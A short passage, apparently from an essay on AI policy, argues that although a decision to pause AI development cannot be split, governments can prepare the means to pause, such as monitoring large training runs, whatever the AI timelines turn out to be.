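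Some decisions can't be divided like this. A government either pauses AI development next year or it doesn't, and the wrong choice would do harm either way. It can still prepare the means to pause, such as ways to monitor large training runs, which would be useful whether human-level AI is two years away or twenty.
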